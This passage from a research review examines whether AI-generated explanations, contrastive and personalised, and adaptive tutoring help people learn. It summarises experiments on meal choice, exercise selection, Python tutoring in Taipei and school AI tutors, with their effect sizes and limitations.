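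| Help from the AI | Immediate benefit | Learning | Learning without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| The same, after people had answered (268 people) | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation produced more learning. People who read that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates still had to use that fact to work out which meal to choose. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants (the paper gives their number as both 270 and 300) and found every significant difference again, with effects of similar size.

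Gajos and Mamykina think that people who see a recommendation can act on it without thinking about the explanation. But people can also learn from an explanation without having to draw the conclusion themselves. In each experiment, people also answered some questions without AI, found out whether they were right, and then read the same kind of explanation. They learned about as much from this (0.320 to 0.354) as from the AI's explanation alone. People may pay more attention to a verdict on their own answer than to a suggestion from a program that could be wrong. The display may also have contributed, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise.

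In these experiments, "learning" meant applying one fact to a new pair of meals within a few minutes. The AI was never wrong, so the experiments don't show what happens when people reason from a false explanation. They might learn the false fact just as well.

### Explaining the mistake people are likely to make

The explanations about meals were the same whatever a person believed. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried to fit explanations to people's likely mistakes. They used contrastive explanations, which give reasons why one answer is right rather than another, and chose as the other answer the one a person would probably have given.

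Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested Pilates for her. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates, including that it is gentle enough for her and is an indoor exercise. The contrastive explanation began by stating that many people would choose resistance training, then explained that resistance training may build more muscle but Pilates does more for flexibility.

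To predict what people would choose, Buçinca and colleagues first asked 20 people without special training to pick exercises for five characters each. They then fitted a formula to these choices:

score of an exercise = the sum, over all features, of (weight of the feature × how well the exercise suits the character on it)

The features were the exercise's intensity, the character's goals, and preferences such as exercising indoors or in a group. The weights measured how much each feature mattered to the 20 people. On choices it had not been fitted to, the formula predicted which of two exercises someone would prefer with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For each new character, the researchers took the highest-scoring exercise, excluding the one the AI had suggested, as the predicted choice.

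The researchers used the same formula, with weights based on an expert's choices, to find the features on which the AI's exercise was better than the predicted one. A language model, GPT-4, turned these differences into sentences.

The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. Everyone solved five problems alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then another five alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. The next table shows people's scores on the last five problems, adjusted for their scores on the first five, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

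| Help | Right answers afterwards (%) | Wrong suggestions followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | |
| Ordinary explanation | 39 | 58 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41 | 54 |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, shown after they chose | 43 | 59 |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47 | 58 |

People learned more from the contrast with the predicted choice than from ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). They learned hardly more from random contrasts than from ordinary explanations. Both kinds of contrast were shorter than ordinary explanations and mentioned only what differed, which could itself have helped people learn, so the six-point difference between them is the best measure of what fitting the explanation added. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise was often a reasonable choice as well, which would have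 made the difference smaller.

The fitted explanations did not reduce overreliance. When the AI's exercise was wrong, the explanation compared it with another wrong exercise that people were less likely to choose, and left out the right one. This problem would be hard to avoid outside an experiment, because a system that can't detect its own mistake can't choose a better contrast.

How competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they learned. Those who came out of a questionnaire as more willing to consider other points of view learned more from the contrast with the predicted choice (52% right afterwards, against 42% for the others). This is a limitation if the people with the firmest misconceptions are also the least willing to consider alternatives.

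### What a system has to know about its user

The formula predicted what an average person would choose. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that modeling each individual would work better, because the 20 people often chose different exercises for the same character. Their own results give this limited support. One group received explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the person's actual choice, which no prediction could improve on, but learned no more than the group whose explanations used predicted choices. However, the group with actual choices saw the explanation only after choosing, and anyone who had already agreed with the AI got an ordinary explanation, so either difference could have hidden a benefit.

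Knowing someone's answer may also not be enough to fit an explanation to them properly. Two people might choose resistance training for Natalie, one because they overlooked her wish to be flexible and the other because they think Pilates doesn't build muscle. An explanation about flexibility would correct only the first mistake. A system also needs information about the reason for the answer, and about how much else the person knows, so that it can leave out what they don't need.

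The simplest way to find out what people believe is to ask, as the chatbot in the conspiracy study did when people stated their evidence. But asking takes time, and people may dislike what follows. In the exercise study, people who had to choose before the AI explained why its answer was better felt less competent and less free to decide than people who saw a contrast beforehand.

A system can also infer what people know from what they do. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues built a program that did this for high-school students in Taipei who were learning to program in Python. A language model read each student's conversations with a chatbot and the changes they made to their code. It estimated how many serious attempts the student had needed, ignoring changes that affected only the layout, and whether the student was asking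 for explanations or just for answers.

The program kept a large set of possible descriptions of the student, each with a starting level, a maximum level and a learning speed. After each problem, it used Bayes' rule to give more weight to the descriptions under which the student's behaviour was likely. It then simulated different sequences of problems, chose the one with the best predicted final performance, and used it to set the difficulty of the next problem.

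Such estimates go wrong if the system misinterprets the evidence. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that a student understands loops. It assumes that students who understand them fail a first attempt 20% of the time, and students who don't, 60%. After one failure, the probability that the student doesn't understand rises to 75%. But if the failure was due to a typing error, which both kinds of student make equally often, the probability should have stayed at 50%. Chung and colleagues say their students rarely got a program right at the first try, often for reasons like this. A system that recorded only right and wrong answers would have rated them as never mastering anything.

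The harm from a wrong guess about what someone knows depends on its direction. A system that overestimates their knowledge may leave out what they most need, and one that underestimates it may cause an expertise reversal effect. A system may also argue against a mistake the person never made. The random contrasts in the exercise study were roughly this kind of error, and people who saw them learned no less than people who saw ordinary explanations. This error may therefore be fairly harmless when the alternatives are all sensible, though a doctor would have little use for a comparison with a clearly unsuitable treatment.

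### Fitted explanations from language models

Language models can write a different explanation for every learner, but the results so far are modest. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an online experiment in which learners who made a mistake saw the correct answer alone, the answer with a prewritten explanation, or both of these plus a language model's explanation of their own error. All three groups learned about equally well, though learners rated explanations as more effective than the correct answer alone.

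The study included only people who knew little about the subject, and the researchers suggest that beginners may be unable to follow an elaborate explanation. This would fit the evidence that learners need some knowledge to use an explanation. It would also mean that identifying a beginner's error is not enough, because the explanation has to use ideas the beginner already understands.

A system that can't tell what a student is thinking could offer several explanations and let the student use whichever helps. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) compared varied explanations with generic ones. Students did almost equally well with either on multiple-choice questions, where nearly everyone scored highly. On questions answered in their own words, students given varied explanations did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant after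 correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.095).

Other studies fitted the material to something besides errors, or let learners decide when they wanted help:

- *Learning in Context* (2025) reports higher scores among people whose course material a language model had personalised than among those with standard material. The test came immediately after a 45-minute lesson, so it doesn't show whether the advantage lasted.
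- Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, offered explanatory feedback on request in seven lessons for trainee tutors. It had a significant benefit in two of them, of 0.28 and 0.33 standard deviations. The researchers adjusted for the tendency of better learners to ask for feedback, but such adjustments can't remove every difference between people who ask and people who don't.

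A language model can also respond to explanations that learners produce themselves. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), 92 people practised calculus for an hour. Some explained their answers in their own words and received feedback from a language model, some chose explanations from a menu, and some didn't explain. The groups did not differ reliably on the test afterwards. On new problems that lacked the information needed to solve them, the people who had practised writing explanations scored about 12 percentage points higher for their explanations, but they were not significantly better at choosing the right answer. Only this group received the model's feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of writing explanations.

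Many of these experiments used models that are now old. Newer models may diagnose errors better, but they won't necessarily teach better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference in learning between students who used GPT-4 and those who used the weaker GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that GPT-3.5 may already have been good enough for most of the tasks.

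### Do experts or beginners gain more?

If people need knowledge to ask good questions and judge the answers, generative AI might help experts more than novices. Contractor and Reyes found some support for this. Students in the lowest quarter by SAT score, a college admission test, gained only 0.06 standard deviations from access to AI, while those in the third quarter gained 0.40. Grades showed a similar pattern. But each quarter had only about 50 students, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison also concerns general academic ability rather than prior knowledge of the topics, because the researchers chose topics that few of the students knew much about.

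The trial in Taipei suggests the opposite. All 770 students in the analysis had the same lectures and chatbot. The program chose the difficulty of each practice problem for half of them, while the rest worked through a fixed sequence. After five months, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without devices. The difference was 0.215 among students who had called themselves beginners and 0.008 among those with some skill in Python.

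This result is less decisive than it looks. The benefit was statistically significant for beginners and not for other students, but a rough calculation from the printed figures suggests that the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The program also fitted the problems, not the explanations, to the students. Students with fitted problems spent more time on the platform and made more attempts, and these differences statistically accounted for nearly all of the gain.

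Still, a difference between the two trials may explain the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes's students had to decide for themselves what to ask, which is hard for someone who doesn't know what they are missing. In Taipei, the program made part of that decision for the students. Human tutors may also do this. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites preliminary evidence that lower-performing students gain more than higher-performing ones when humans and AI tutor them together.

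Some evidence that AI helps novices comes from their performance while using it. In *Exploring the Potential of Generative AI to Support Non-experts*, Ochoa, Huang and Shao had people analyse educational data with ChatGPT, and novices scored almost as well as experts. Contractor and Reyes also cite workplace studies in which AI helped weaker performers most. But if the AI does most of the work, novices and experts will produce similar results even when the novices have learned nothing.

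In ordinary schools, whether students use the AI can matter more than how well it explains. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach students instead of giving them answers. Students assigned to use it gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics over a school year. They also got the exercises on Khan Academy, the learning site Khanmigo belongs to, so the tutor may not have caused all of the gain.

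*Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials in which elementary-school pupils had time set aside for an AI reading program. Nearly half of the pupils left to work alone never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Having a human tutor there to encourage them added one to four minutes.
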